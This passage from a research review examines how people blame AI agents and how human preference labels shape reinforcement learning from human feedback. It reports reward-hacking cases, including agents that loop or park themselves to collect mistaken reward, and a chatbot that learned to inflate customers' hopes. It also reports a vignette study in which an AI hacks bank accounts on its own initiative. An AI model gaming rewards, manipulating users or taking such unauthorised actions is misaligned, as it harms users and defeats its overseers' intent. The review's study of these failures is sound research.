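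Guglielmo and Malle tested the order of the questions by describing bad events and letting people ask for more information. People mostly asked about causes first, then intention, then reasons. They showed the same priorities when they had only two seconds to accept or refuse each piece of information.

Malle and colleagues also dispute Alicke's reading of the story about John. Students may have reasonably inferred that a driver hiding cocaine would go faster and pay less attention to the road. Alicke did not measure whether they made this inference, so the experiment can't distinguish a wish to blame John from a guess about how he drove.

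Monroe and Malle then ran four studies to test whether people are reluctant to give up blame. They told people about a harmful act, asked how much blame the person who did it deserved, and then gave them new information. People lowered their ratings after learning of a good excuse about as readily as they raised them after learning of a bad reason. If they had wanted to blame, they should have lowered their ratings less readily. This is good evidence against a general wish to blame, though it doesn't rule out bias in cases that provoke stronger feelings than a short story does.

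The two theories predict different reactions when someone corrects a mistake about an agent's options. Suppose a labeller marks the agent down because it didn't ask, then learns that it couldn't send messages. Under the path model, the labeller should lower the blame. Under Alicke's model, a labeller who is angry about the lost files may look for another fault, such as the agent's failure to stop.

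### Perceived minds and machines

In both theories, what someone knew and intended is important in judging blame, so blame for a machine could depend on how much of a mind people think it has. Psychologists often divide perceived mind into agency, the capacity to plan and choose, and experience, the capacity to feel.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan (2024) tested whether changing a device's label alone affects blame. They wrote 24 short accounts of accidents involving a device, which they called either an "autonomous robot" or a "machine". In one, a worker repairing a conveyor belt is hit in the shoulder by a metal rod that the device is moving. Each of 145 participants read eight accounts, four with each label.

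On seven-point scales, participants rated robots 0.27 points higher than machines on agency and 0.29 points higher on blame. In a second experiment with 143 people, the differences were 0.30 and 0.35. Participants rated both kinds of device as having almost no capacity to feel, so perceived feelings can't explain the extra blame. The differences are small, but the accounts were otherwise identical.

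In a third experiment, 282 people read about a military robot that fired during a raid in which a civilian girl was fatally injured. Some read that the robot had advanced sensors and other sophisticated abilities, while the rest read that its abilities were more basic. Participants rated the advanced robot higher for agency (4.24 compared with 3.15) and blame (3.53 compared with 2.95). They blamed the officer and the operator more than either robot.

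Dawtry and Callan conclude that people blame robots more because they see more agency in them. When they accounted for perceived agency in the first experiment, the effect of the label on blame fell from 0.29 to 0.14. However, they assumed that perceived agency leads to blame and did not test the reverse. Alicke's model suggests the reverse is possible, since people who already blame a robot may exaggerate its control over what happened.

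*It's the AI's fault, not mine* (Joo, 2024) studied moral failures based on real incidents, such as photo software that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first study, 180 people divided responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. They assigned the AI about 3.8 percentage points more of the responsibility for each extra point of mind they perceived in it on a seven-point scale.

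That result was only a correlation, so Joo varied the description of the AI in a second study, with 163 participants. Some read about a failure by an AI called "Tay", described as a tall 30-year-old man who liked hiking and coffee, owned a dog and loved *Star Wars*. Others read about the same failure without these details. The personal details raised blame for the AI by 0.66 points on a seven-point scale. They did not reliably change how much people liked or trusted it, which is some evidence that general dislike of the AI did not cause the extra blame.

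A third study, of 101 people, found a similar effect (d = 0.35), but Joo used a one-sided test, and the result would not have been significant at the usual threshold in a two-sided test. Across all three studies, participants assigned less responsibility to the AI than to the people and organisations involved, even when the AI was described as humanlike.

These findings may matter more for blame after an accident than for preference labels. A labeller usually compares two runs by the same model or by similar ones. If the labeller attributes the same degree of mind to both, any extra blame should apply equally to both and leave the preference unchanged. Perceived mind could still affect ratings of a single run, or comparisons in which one run sounds more human. None of these experiments tested preference labels.

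### What the machine knew

Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, asked whether people attribute guilty states of mind, such as knowingly taking a risk, to machines. Their 513 participants read about "Jarvis", a farm employee, a company or a robot that could make its own decisions, depending on the version. Jarvis uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater, but knows about the pollution in only some versions. The season is then either dry, so people fall seriously ill, or rainy, so nobody is harmed.

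Knowledge had by far the largest effect on blame. Participants judged the action about equally wrong whether an employee, a company or a robot had done it, and they attributed similar knowledge to each. To check whether participants meant the attributions of knowledge literally, Stuart and Kneer also offered more cautious wordings, such as that Jarvis "had information" about the pollution. Participants favoured these wordings no more for the robot than for the person.

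The effect of knowledge is evidence that blame depends on what people think was in the machine's mind, but it also fits the view that alternatives matter. A robot has a reason to look for another fertiliser only if it knows about the pollution. Knowledge therefore changes what the robot could reasonably have done, in the strictest sense of "could have".

Stuart and Kneer also found that people blamed the robot less when its action made people ill than when nobody was harmed. They suggest that after real harm, people want to find a human who can answer for it, so they stop treating the robot as the culprit. The effect was weak. It was barely statistically significant when the robot knew about the pollution, and not significant when it didn't.

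If the effect is real, it runs in the opposite direction to outcome bias. Stuart and Kneer warn that an AI that learns from people's criticism could come to prefer riskier situations if people criticise it less when harm occurs. They did not train a system to test this.

### Robots that refuse to make a sacrifice

People sometimes blame a robot more than a human for the same decision, so more mind doesn't always mean more blame. In a 2015 study by Malle and another group of colleagues, summarised by Stuart and Kneer, participants considered a runaway rail vehicle heading towards several people. A human or a robot could divert it onto another track, where it would kill one person instead. Participants thought diverting the vehicle was less wrong for a robot than for a human, and they blamed a robot more than a human for not saving the larger number.

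A follow-up in 2016 compared a human with a humanlike robot, a mechanical robot and an AI in a box. People blamed the humanlike robot about as much as the human for not making the sacrifice, but blamed the two less humanlike machines more. If blame simply rose with how humanlike an agent's mind seemed, the result would have been the opposite. According to Dawtry and Callan, a 2021 study of people in the United States and Japan also found that they blamed robots more than humans for not making the sacrifice.

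The human and the robot had the same two options, so their options don't explain the difference in blame. Malle's group concluded that people apply different moral norms to humans and robots. For example, people may expect a machine to choose the option that saves more lives. A supporter of norm theory could reply that this expectation makes the sacrifice easier to imagine when a robot refuses to make it. The experiment shows that people expect different things of robots, but not whether those expectations affect blame directly or by changing which alternative comes to mind.

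The result also complicates the argument that labellers will teach agents to do nothing. In several of these dilemmas, people blamed humans more than machines for acting, and machines more than humans for failing to act. Omission bias may therefore be weaker when people judge machines. But choosing between one death and several in a rail dilemma is very different from deciding whether to delete a folder.

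### Could the machine have done otherwise?

People can fault a machine for not taking another option only if they think it had some choice. Their answers about this seem to depend on how they are asked. In one study that Stuart and Kneer describe, about 60% of participants said a particular robot had no mind. Yet across several experiments by Malle and colleagues, 60% to 70% felt comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms.

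The reasons people give for blame suggest that choice matters to them. Participants in a 2016 study by John Voiklis and colleagues explained their blame for robots and humans in the same ways, by mentioning the agent's thoughts, intentions and capacity to choose. Sophie van der Woerdt and Pim Haselager found that people blamed a robot more when it seemed to fail through lack of effort than through lack of ability. Unlike a robot that lacks the ability to do a task, one that didn't try could apparently have succeeded.

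Malle and colleagues add that an agent is open to blame only if it can understand and remember norms and change its behaviour to follow them. This condition is hard to apply to software agents. An agent that keeps no memory between tasks can't learn from an employee's complaint, but its developer may be able to train a later version on the complaint. People who blame the agent may be thinking of a machine that can improve, or may be using its name to mean the company that can improve it.

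Judgements about mind and judgements about alternatives may be parts of the same process. Dawtry and Callan write that agency includes the freedom to choose different behaviours in the same situation, which implies that a robot with agency could have acted differently. Someone who reads that an "autonomous robot" hit a worker may imagine it noticing the worker and stopping, but may not imagine a "machine" doing so. In that case, the label would increase blame by adding to the alternatives people imagine.

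The experiment with the military robot fits this explanation well, because better sensors would give a robot more chances to recognise a civilian. Joo's second study fits it less well, because owning a dog and liking *Star Wars* gave the AI no new way to avoid the failure. But these details raised participants' ratings of its agency from 2.88 to 3.69, so they may have made it seem more able to choose.

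Dawtry and Callan, Joo, and Stuart and Kneer did not ask participants which alternatives they had imagined. An experiment could separate the explanations by describing the office agent to half the participants as a humanlike assistant and to the other half as a plain program. Some participants in each group would also see a full list of what the agent could have done. If a humanlike description increases blame by making more options seem available, the list should remove most of that increase. If the increase stays just as large, people are probably responding to the agent's apparent mind itself.

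## Do people who compare AI behaviour judge it against the best option?

Studies of blame mostly concern a single event that has already gone wrong, whereas labellers usually see two segments of behaviour and pick the better one. The partial return model assumes that they judge each segment by adding up its rewards, while the regret model assumes that they compare it with the best available behaviour. Only the regret model therefore requires labellers to imagine an alternative. The two models predict different choices, so researchers can check both against real labels.

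### The delivery van study

Knox and colleagues tested both models with a simple computer game in which a van drives around a 10-by-10 grid. Reaching the destination earns 50 points and hitting a sheep loses 50, and either one ends the game. Any other move loses 1 point on ordinary road or 2 on brick. Some squares also have a coin, which adds 1 point, or a roadblock, which takes 1 away. The coins never run out, but a coin at best makes up for the point lost by moving, so the van can't gain points by driving in circles.

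Knox and colleagues recruited the participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. The participants learned the rules by driving the van through practice maps, with the points described as dollars, and then drove it twice on the map they were about to judge. Each compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments, and could prefer one, call them the same or answer "can't tell". Knox and colleagues excluded the "can't tell" answers, as well as people who did badly on questions about the rules or who preferred hitting a sheep to avoiding one. That left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

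Suppose the van is ten moves from the destination along ordinary road. Its best possible score is 41, from nine moves that lose 1 point each and a final move that earns 50. In one segment it drives three squares closer, and in another it drives three squares the wrong way. Both segments have a partial return of −3, so the partial return model predicts that labellers will split evenly between them. But the van can still finish with a total of 41 points after the first segment and only 35 after the second, so the regrets are 0 and 6. The regret model predicts that labellers will choose the first segment more than 99% of the time.

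Knox and colleagues measured how well each model predicted labels it had not been fitted to. They used test loss, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to the labels people chose.

| Model | Test loss | Typical probability given to the real label |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing (always 50%) | 0.69 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the losses back into probabilities. The regret model did better, but it was still far from predicting each choice. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, since no model can have a loss below 0.69 on a pair that people called the same. The map was also a hard test for the regret model, because Knox and colleagues had designed it so that people could easily spot bad driving but would often struggle to find the best route.

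A second analysis used pairs of segments with the same difference in partial return to check whether anything else affected people's choices. People tended to prefer the segment in which the van's prospects had improved more, with a correlation of at least 0.3, so they were considering more than the points earned within the segment.

Knox and colleagues then used the labels to learn a set of rewards under each model, and worked out the best way to drive given those rewards. They scored the driving on a scale where random moves get 0 and the best possible driving gets 1, and counted anything above 0.9 as near-optimal. With about 180 or more labels, both models always produced near-optimal driving, though the regret model's average score was almost always slightly higher. With between 18 and 90 labels, the regret model's driving was near-optimal more often. Knox and colleagues had also collected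 a second batch of labels purely to help the partial return model, which produced worse-than-random driving without them.

In a 2015 study by Mark Ho and colleagues, people's feedback on an action also often reflected how good it was compared with the best action, rather than the immediate reward it earned, according to *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025).

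### Good decisions or good results

It would be natural to conclude that labellers reward good decisions, as the regret model assumes. The van study can't establish this, because nothing in the game depends on chance. If every move has a certain result, the regret of a segment simplifies to:

regret = value of the starting position − (rewards collected + value of the final position)

The value of a position is the most the van can still earn from there, so the formula measures how much the segment reduced the van's possible total. A labeller who cares about decisions asks whether the van chose the best moves, while one who cares about expected results asks how much better or worse off it ended up. In this game they always reach the same number, because the van never faces a gamble. They would disagree about someone who buys a lottery ticket and wins.

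The second analysis also leaves open whether labellers used a counterfactual. Knox and colleagues combined the values of the starting and final positions into one measure of how much the van's prospects had changed. A labeller who simply noticed that the van was getting closer to its destination would produce the same correlation as one who used a counterfactual, picturing the best route and comparing the van's moves with it.

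The participants also knew the van's options unusually well. They had driven it on the same map, and knew that it could move in only four directions and what each move would cost. A labeller who reads a software agent's log has no such experience. The study suggests that people can judge behaviour against something close to the best option when they know the options, but it provides little evidence about how they judge when they have to guess them.

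Neither this study nor the later ones that used similar games varied mutability. In the regret model, people compare behaviour with the best option, however hard that option is to think of. Norm theory predicts that they compare it with whatever comes to mind most easily, such as the van's usual route or a turning it only just missed. On a small map, the best option will often also be the easiest to think of. To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would need maps where the best route is hard to imagine and a slightly worse one is obvious, and would have to check which route people used as their standard.

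### An option that was never there

A labeller who wrongly believes that the office agent could have messaged the employee can give very misleading feedback. In run 1, the agent reports that it couldn't free the space, which is its best option and worth 6 points. In run 2, an agent on another server takes an option worth 4 points when its best was worth 5. The regrets are therefore 0 for run 1 and 1 for run 2. Under the regret model, a labeller who knows the agents' real options prefers run 1 with probability logistic(1 − 0), or 0.73.

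If the labeller thinks the agent in run 1 could have sent a message worth 10 points, the probability falls to logistic(1 − 4), or 0.05, so the label will almost always favour the worse decision.

When both runs start from the same situation, a message imagined in both adds 4 to each regret and cancels out. If run 1 is again worth 6, the best available, and run 2 is worth 4, the labeller prefers run 1 with a probability of 0.88, whether or not they imagine the message.

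| Starting points | Imagined option worth 10 | Regret of run 1 | Regret of run 2 | Probability of preferring run 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | None | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| Different | In run 1 only | 4 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Same | None | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Same | In both runs | 4 | 6 | 0.88 |
| Same | In run 1 only | 4 | 2 | 0.12 |

In the last row, the labeller thinks of the message while reading run 1 but not run 2, even though both agents were in the same position. A perfectly consistent labeller would never do this, but a real one might, because according to norm theory each event brings its own comparison cases to mind. For example, run 1 might contain a long pause just before the agent gives up, which makes the labeller think "it could have asked", while run 2 moves straight from one command to the next. This prediction comes from studies of how people judge people, and the experiments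 with the van did not test for it.

Imagined options are therefore most concerning when a labeller rates a single run, because there is no comparison with a second run to cancel out the error. The error also remains when the labeller compares runs from different situations, or when the alternative comes to mind for only one of the runs.

The cancellation also removes the benefit of comparing with the best option. When both runs have the same best option, the labeller is in effect comparing 6 with 4, and would give the same label without thinking about alternatives. Imagined options can therefore do the most harm in the same comparisons where knowing the real options would help most.

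### Showing, training and asking

If labellers don't naturally judge by the model a developer assumes, the developer could change the model or try to change how the labellers judge. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried the second approach in a series of experiments, most with the delivery game. In each, they encouraged groups of labellers to follow a particular model, then checked whether that model predicted those groups' labels better than a control group's.

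In the first experiment, 39 people saw each segment's partial return, 43 saw its regret, and a control group of 42 saw neither. All were asked which segment showed better behaviour, and nobody told them to use the numbers. The labels from each group that saw numbers still moved towards the model that uses those numbers (p < 0.01), and the rewards learned from those labels generally led to better driving. A developer couldn't do this in practice, because calculating the numbers requires knowing the rewards that the labels are supposed to reveal.

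The second experiment used a more practical method, with 10 people in each group. Participants learned to calculate either partial return or regret, practised with feedback, and then labelled 50 pairs without seeing the numbers. Both kinds of training shifted their labels in the intended direction (p < 0.01). Compared with a learner trained on the control group's labels, one trained on the regret group's labels drove better, and one trained on the partial return group's labels drove worse. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse driving to gaps in the information that partial return labels provide.

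To keep the regret training simple, the researchers taught people to work out how much a segment had changed the van's expected total. This method gives the right answer in a game without chance, but participants learned to judge results, so the experiment doesn't show that people can learn to imagine the best available decision and compare the van's behaviour with it.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues next tested whether the training carried over to another game, again with 10 people per group. After learning to label the van's driving, participants labelled the movements of a spaceship trying to reach Earth, under different rules. Training in partial return still had a clear effect (p < 0.01), but training in regret had no clear effect. People trained in regret reported more trouble concentrating and following the method, so the researchers suspect that the calculation had tired them. Training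 in regret also had less room to improve the results, because the regret model already described the untrained control group better than the partial return model described people trained to use partial return.

This last comparison supports the original van study, since it suggests that people lean towards regret without encouragement, even in a different game. It also suggests they do so by intuition rather than arithmetic. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues propose that future training build on quick impressions, because explicit calculation may be too much work.

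The cheapest change is to the question. In the next experiment, each of three groups had nine people and saw the same segments under a different question:

- The control group answered "Which path do you prefer?"
- A second group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", which was meant to encourage partial return.
- A third group answered "Which path reflects better decision-making?", which was meant to encourage regret.

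Asking people about immediate outcomes moved their labels slightly towards partial return (p < 0.05). Asking about decision-making moved them slightly towards regret, but this change could have been due to chance. The learner drove better with the labels from either question than with the control group's labels.

The final experiment is the most relevant to the lottery ticket problem because it added chance to the game. Some squares became tunnels that sent the van to another tunnel at random, without penalty. A van should enter a tunnel when it is far from the destination, since it will probably come out somewhere better, but not when it is already close. Chance could now make a good decision end badly or a bad one end well, so judging decisions was no longer the same as judging expected results.

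Each group of ten people answered one of three questions. The control question and the one about decision-making were the same as before. The third, "Which path do you prefer to start with?", was meant to make people think about where the van had ended up as well as the points it had collected. Neither this question nor the one about decision-making had a significant effect in the intended direction. The decision-making question even seemed to push people slightly away from regret on a simpler measure, the share of labels that the regret model predicted correctly.

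The question about which path to start with moved labels towards regret (p < 0.05), although it was meant to draw attention to results. Perhaps "start with" made people think of the segment as a plan they would have to follow, and so consider its risks. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had not predicted the effect, and with several comparisons in one experiment, a single result at this level could easily be due to chance.

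| What the experiment changed | People in each group | Effect on partial return | Effect on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the numbers | 39 to 43 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people in the same game | 10 | Clear | Clear |
| Trained people, then changed games | 10 | Clear | None |
| Changed the question | 9 | Small | Not significant |
| Changed the question in a game with chance | 10 | Not tested | Not significant for the intended question |

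Most of these groups were very small. Each person gave dozens of labels, and the statistical tests compared individual labels, so a few participants with unusual habits could have strongly influenced the results. The first experiment, with about 40 people per group, is the most reliable, but it is also the one developers can't copy.

Even so, the results matter for anyone who wants labellers to disregard luck. Asking them explicitly about "better decision-making" would be an easy remedy for outcome bias, but so far there is little evidence that this wording changes how people label. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest that developers might instead deliberately collect both labels based on results and labels based on regret. The first kind could teach an agent that winning the lottery is better than losing it, and the second could teach it not to buy the ticket.

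### What labellers expect to happen next

A segment usually ends before the task does, so a labeller has to guess what will follow. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that these guesses deserve a place in the model. They propose that people score a segment by its "bootstrapped return":

bootstrapped return = rewards collected in the segment + the labeller's estimate of what will follow

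The estimate can be wrong. In the main example, a person wants a robot to reach treasure quickly, and each step carries a small penalty. Segment A is one step to the left edge of a grid, and segment B is two steps towards the treasure. A person who thinks the left edge is a dead end prefers B, but one who thinks the grid wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right near the treasure, prefers A.

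For example, suppose the second person thinks the rest of the journey is worth 9 points from the left edge and 6 points from where B ends. Segment A then scores −1 + 9 = 8, and B scores −2 + 6 = 4. If the first person thinks the rest is worth only 2 points from the left edge, A scores −1 + 2 = 1 and B still scores 4. The second person therefore favours A and the first favours B, although they want the same thing and disagree only about the map.

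A learner can separate the two people's shared goal from their different beliefs because the reward for a move counts wherever the move occurs in a segment, while the estimate counts only for the position where the segment ends. If people like segments that stop at the left edge but not segments that pass through it, they probably expect something good to follow and don't value the edge itself.

Marklund and Van Roy tested this with two simulated people on a 5-by-5 grid. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The learner recovered the same goal from each person's choices, though it needed about 15,000 choices for reasonable accuracy. Learning was faster when the two segments being compared ended in the same place, because the estimates of what would follow then cancelled out.

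This is the counterpart of the cancellation in the office example. If two runs start at the same point, mistakes about the best thing the agent could have done cancel out, and if they end at the same point, so do mistakes about what it will do next. Comparing two complete runs on the same task avoids most of both problems, because the runs start at the same point and leave nothing to predict. Both problems remain when people compare short clips from different parts of different runs.

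Learning people's goals from their labels is harder when they judge by regret and are wrong about what is possible. Marklund and Van Roy considered three kinds of learner, which assumed that such labels reflected partial return, regret or bootstrapped return. Even with unlimited data, none could reliably recover the person's goals. If someone who believes that the grid wraps around treats a move into the left wall as the best available, the learner infers that the person likes the move itself, and a robot trained on the resulting reward would keep driving into the wall.

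A labeller who wrongly thinks an agent can send messages makes the same sort of mistake. By analogy, training might teach the agent to keep looking for a messaging tool it doesn't have, because the labeller counts the search as a step towards the best result. The analysis covers only grids and simulated choices, so an experiment would be needed to find out whether this happens with real labellers and software agents.

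Labellers' expectations may also depend on the AI they are judging. When Liang and colleagues trained a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings, they found no reliable link between customers' satisfaction straight after the conversation and how well their decision turned out. The two were correlated when the chatbot was trained on simulated hindsight. The first chatbot had learned to raise customers' hopes, so their guesses about the outcome were no longer very informative.

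*SP3O* (2026) proposes a less demanding assumption, that labellers can predict what this particular agent will do next. They may be able to learn this by watching the agent for a while. They don't need to know the best thing any agent could do, which would require knowledge of options that this agent may never try.

### Reading regret as reward

Most developers assume that labels reflect partial return and treat what they learn from them as rewards. If people judge by regret instead, these developers are training agents on something that isn't reward. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out the consequences of this mistake in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*.

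The learner would end up with an estimate of each action's advantage, which is 0 for the best action and lower for the rest. If the estimate were perfect, mistaking it for the reward would do no harm. An agent that maximised this "reward" would always take the best action, since every other action scores below 0. It might even learn faster than with the true rewards, because it would find out whether each move was good immediately rather than at the end of the task.

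Small errors in estimated scores can add up. Suppose four moves that take the van around a block each have an estimated score of 0.05 when the true figure is 0 or less. Each lap then adds 0.2 points, and there is no limit on laps. The van will never make the delivery, because circling forever adds more points than any single arrival could. If every possible loop scores slightly below zero, the van will instead try to finish as soon as it can. This is a problem in tasks that should continue, such as watching a server for faults.

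Knox and colleagues checked this explanation in 1,080 training runs on 90 small maps, using labels that a computer generated from the regret model. They compared two agents trained on the same estimates. One agent treated the estimates as rewards to collect over time, and the other took the highest-scoring action at each step. The agents performed differently in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better. In the other two, both agents drove almost perfectly.

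The second agent avoids the problem because it never adds up scores over time. Developers who still want to treat the estimates as rewards can reduce the risk by including some segments that continue after the task has ended, when there is nothing more to gain or lose. This pulls the score of the best action in each situation towards 0, its correct value. Knox and colleagues think the mistake's mild effects may explain why the usual method works so well despite a poor model of how people choose. They still warn against relying on it, because it often leaves agents with an arbitrary tendency to finish too early or not at all.

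The consequences can be much worse if labellers reward promising situations. An advantage is never above zero, so with accurate estimates an agent gains nothing by going round in circles. But a situation can have a high value because of what it leads to, and an agent rewarded with this value can collect it repeatedly by staying put. Marklund and colleagues show this with an agent that moves between three situations. It loses nothing while it waits in the first, loses 1 point passing through the second, and earns a large reward in the third, which sends it back to the start.

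Suppose the wait lasts 100 steps on average and the reward is 20 points. A full circuit takes about 102 steps and earns 19 points, or roughly 0.19 per step. Suppose also that the learner gives the second situation a reward of 1 point, because labellers liked seeing the agent there. Staying there forever then seems to earn 1 point per step, compared with only about 0.21 for the circuit. So the agent stays, and actually loses 1 point per step.

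In a 2018 experiment by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, agents learned to play Atari games from human feedback. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player must use a ladder to reach a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there, because the learned reward function rewarded it just for being close to the key.

### Evidence from language models

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the differences between these models of preference largely disappear when training treats a language model's whole answer as a single step. The differences matter more for agents, which take many steps and often miss a better option along the way. No one yet seems to have run an equivalent of the van study in which people label a language-model agent's runs and the researchers know what its real options were.

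In the closest work so far, *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) test a training method they built called RePO, which scores each step of an answer by its estimated regret. They cite Kahneman and Miller's norm theory and Byrne's review as evidence that people judge reasoning by imagining how it might continue and what else the writer could have done. They compare RePO with several existing methods, including DPO, a standard method that trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model, and KTO, which draws on Kahneman and Tversky's work on how people weigh gains and losses.

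RePO clearly beat DPO in most tests, but its results against KTO were mixed. On one benchmark, a small Qwen3 model trained with RePO won 36.6% of comparisons after an adjustment for answer length, against 34.7% with KTO and 23.9% with DPO. On a harder benchmark, KTO led RePO by about three percentage points with the small model and nearly four with a larger one. RePO and KTO shared the lead on mathematics problems.

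Kim and colleagues also looked in the trained models for a tendency they assumed people have, which is to think less of a correct solution if its ending is missing. They cut the last part off correct solutions and labelled the shortened versions as worse than the full ones. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the small DPO model's score on school mathematics from 72.6% to 77.7%, but made almost no difference to RePO, which already scored 80.5%. They conclude that their method already reflects this tendency.

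No human labellers took part. Language models produced the answers for the general tests and graded the results, while the mathematics labels depended only on whether each solution was correct. Training with a regret formula can work well even if nobody judges by regret, just as many successful models have been trained with the partial return formula even though it describes people's choices less well.

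## Do imagined alternatives drive blame for AI agents?

The ideal test of whether an imagined alternative increases blame would hold constant everything the agent knew and did, and change only what would have happened if it had acted differently. One study of a person working with an AI comes close to this. In most other studies, participants rate both blame and how likely the harm would have been without the agent, which shows whether the two judgements are correlated but not whether either affects the other. Studies of self-driving cars often vary how skilled or careful the car seems. This probably changes what people think the car could have done, but researchers rarely check this.

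### Evidence from judgements of people

Suppose two employees each leave a laptop under a window, and rain gets in and ruins both laptops. Only one of the employees knew that the window leaked. *Counterfactuals, Control, and Causation* (Gilbert, Tenney and colleagues, 2015) reports three experiments on how such knowledge affects judgments of cause. Participants rated actors who knew something relevant to the outcome as more of a cause than ignorant actors who did exactly the same thing, even when nobody had meant any harm or done anything immoral. Many legal and moral theories would instead say that this knowledge matters to blame but not to cause, because the actions had the same effect.

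Imagined alternatives seemed to explain the difference. When an actor had relevant knowledge, participants thought of more ways the actor could have changed the outcome, and this went with higher causal ratings. The same process could explain why Stuart and Kneer's participants blamed a robot more when it knew it was causing pollution. However, Gilbert and colleagues varied what the actors knew, not what participants imagined. Participants might have thought of more ways to save the laptop because they already saw the knowledgeable employee as more of a cause.

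Gerstenberg and colleagues built a computer program based on the link between causes and alternatives, called the counterfactual simulation model (2021). *Towards a computational model of responsibility judgments in sequential human-AI collaboration* (Tsirtsis, Gomez-Rodriguez and Gerstenberg) later extended it to people working with an AI. The original model tests whether one billiard ball, A, caused another, B, to drop into a pocket. It removes A or moves it slightly, then uses a physics engine (software that calculates how objects move) to calculate where B would have gone. It repeats this many times with small random variations. If B misses the pocket in 90 out of 100 runs without A, the estimated chance that A made the difference is 0.9. These estimates accurately predict people's causal ratings.

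Later versions replace the physics engine with a model of how people plan, so the program can simulate what would have happened if someone had decided differently. Decisions are harder to simulate than collisions because they depend on what people know.

### Changing what would have happened

Tsirtsis and colleagues' study used a simple computer map on which a woman, Jane, and an AI share a car and have to reach her workplace before time runs out. Jane knows which roads are closed and where traffic tends to build up, but not where it has built up today. The AI knows about today's traffic but not the closures, and neither knows about accidents. At some point the AI asks Jane which of them should drive the rest of the way, and she decides.

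Fifty people watched 16 failed commutes and rated from 0 to 100 how responsible Jane and the AI each were. The commutes came in eight pairs. In each pair, the car took the same route, Jane made the same decision, and they ran out of time in the same way. Only the traffic at one spot differed, so that the other driver would have arrived on time in one version but not in the second. The researchers flipped one map in each pair so that participants wouldn't recognise it.

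Participants rated Jane 6.5 points more responsible on average when the other decision would have worked. The 95% interval was −0.75 to 13.78, so the true effect could be anywhere between about zero and twice that size. Many participants held her more responsible, but others gave her the same rating or a slightly lower one.

Jane couldn't see whether the traffic at that spot was heavy, so a judge who cared only about what she knew would have ignored it. If the effect is real, it resembles Baron and Hershey's finding that people thought less of a gambler's choice when the rejected bet turned out well. Participants also held Jane more responsible when she had made the worse decision given what she knew. The quality of her decision did not affect how they rated the AI.

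Tsirtsis and colleagues then built a model to predict the ratings. For Jane, it combined how promising the other decision had looked to her with how likely it was to have succeeded. For the AI, it used how likely the car was to have arrived on time without any help from the AI, along with whatever responsibility was left after Jane's share. They compared this model with a much simpler one that counted only how long each had controlled the car. In the table, a correlation of 1 is a perfect match with the average ratings, and the error is in points on the 100-point scale.

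| Model | Jane: correlation | Jane: typical error | AI: correlation | AI: typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in control | 0.38 | 13.0 | 0.96 | 4.4 |
| Counterfactual model | 0.83 | 7.9 | 0.64 | 11.6 |

People seem to have judged Jane by what she could have done and the AI by what it did. But ratings of the AI varied little between commutes, so the correlations for the AI depend on small differences between 16 averages. The model also uses a different kind of counterfactual for each, changing Jane's decision but removing the AI altogether. Participants may have thought that the AI could have chosen a better road, which the model doesn't take into account.

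Tsirtsis and colleagues also tested parts of the model for Jane separately. A version that used only how promising the other decision had looked did almost as well as the full model, while one that used only that decision's real chance of success did worst of the six they compared, below even time in control. Participants therefore seem to have judged Jane mostly by whether she had a good reason to choose differently, which is close to the strictest sense of "could have", and much less by whether doing so would have worked.

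People also varied a great deal. Time in control best predicted how 21 of the 50 participants rated Jane, and the full model did so for only three. A counterfactual model can therefore fit the average rating well even when many people hardly used counterfactuals.

### Equally necessary but not equally blamed

The AI in the commuting study only drove a car around a map. In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) studied an AI more like the agents people now use for office work. In their story, a popular AI hacks hundreds of accounts at a bank after a conversation with a user, and the bank and its clients lose millions of dollars.

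Participants rated each party from 0 to 100 on how much it had caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also rated how likely the losses would have been without that party's contribution. A low rating here means that participants saw the contribution as necessary for the losses to happen.

In the first study, Henry asks the AI only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack the bank. The 50 participants rated the AI as more of a cause than Henry (80 against 42) and more to blame (78 against 45). They also thought the losses would have been less likely without the AI (16) than without Henry (38). We would expect these results if counterfactuals drive blame, but also if people simply blame whoever chose to commit the crime.

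The other four studies changed who decided what:

- Study 2 compared the original story with one in which Henry, now described as malicious, orders the hack. In another version, he only mentions wanting money for a political campaign, and the AI decides for itself to seek money and influence.
- Study 3 swapped the roles, so that the AI gives Henry an instruction and he does the hacking.
- Study 4 added the AI's developer, which had released the AI without acting on its safety tests or without testing it properly.
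- Study 5 divided the AI into a language model that plans the hack and a software tool that carries it out.

Just over 50 participants read each version in Study 2, and about 80 read each version in the later studies. The last two columns of the table show how likely participants thought the losses would have been without each party.

| Study | Who chose the hack | Blame for AI | Blame for Henry | Losses without AI | Losses without Henry |
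|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | AI | 78 | 45 | 16 | 38 |
| 2 | Henry, who ordered it | 47 | 87 | 22 | 24 |
| 2 | AI | 74 | 50 | 19 | 41 |
| 2 | AI, which also set the goal | 73 | 49 | 29 | 48 |
| 3 | AI, which ordered it | 57 | 87 | 31 | 29 |
| 3 | Henry | 26 | 94 | 46 | 23 |
| 4 | Henry, who ordered it | 49 | 88 | 24 | 59 |
| 4 | AI | 68 | 36 | 19 | 57 |
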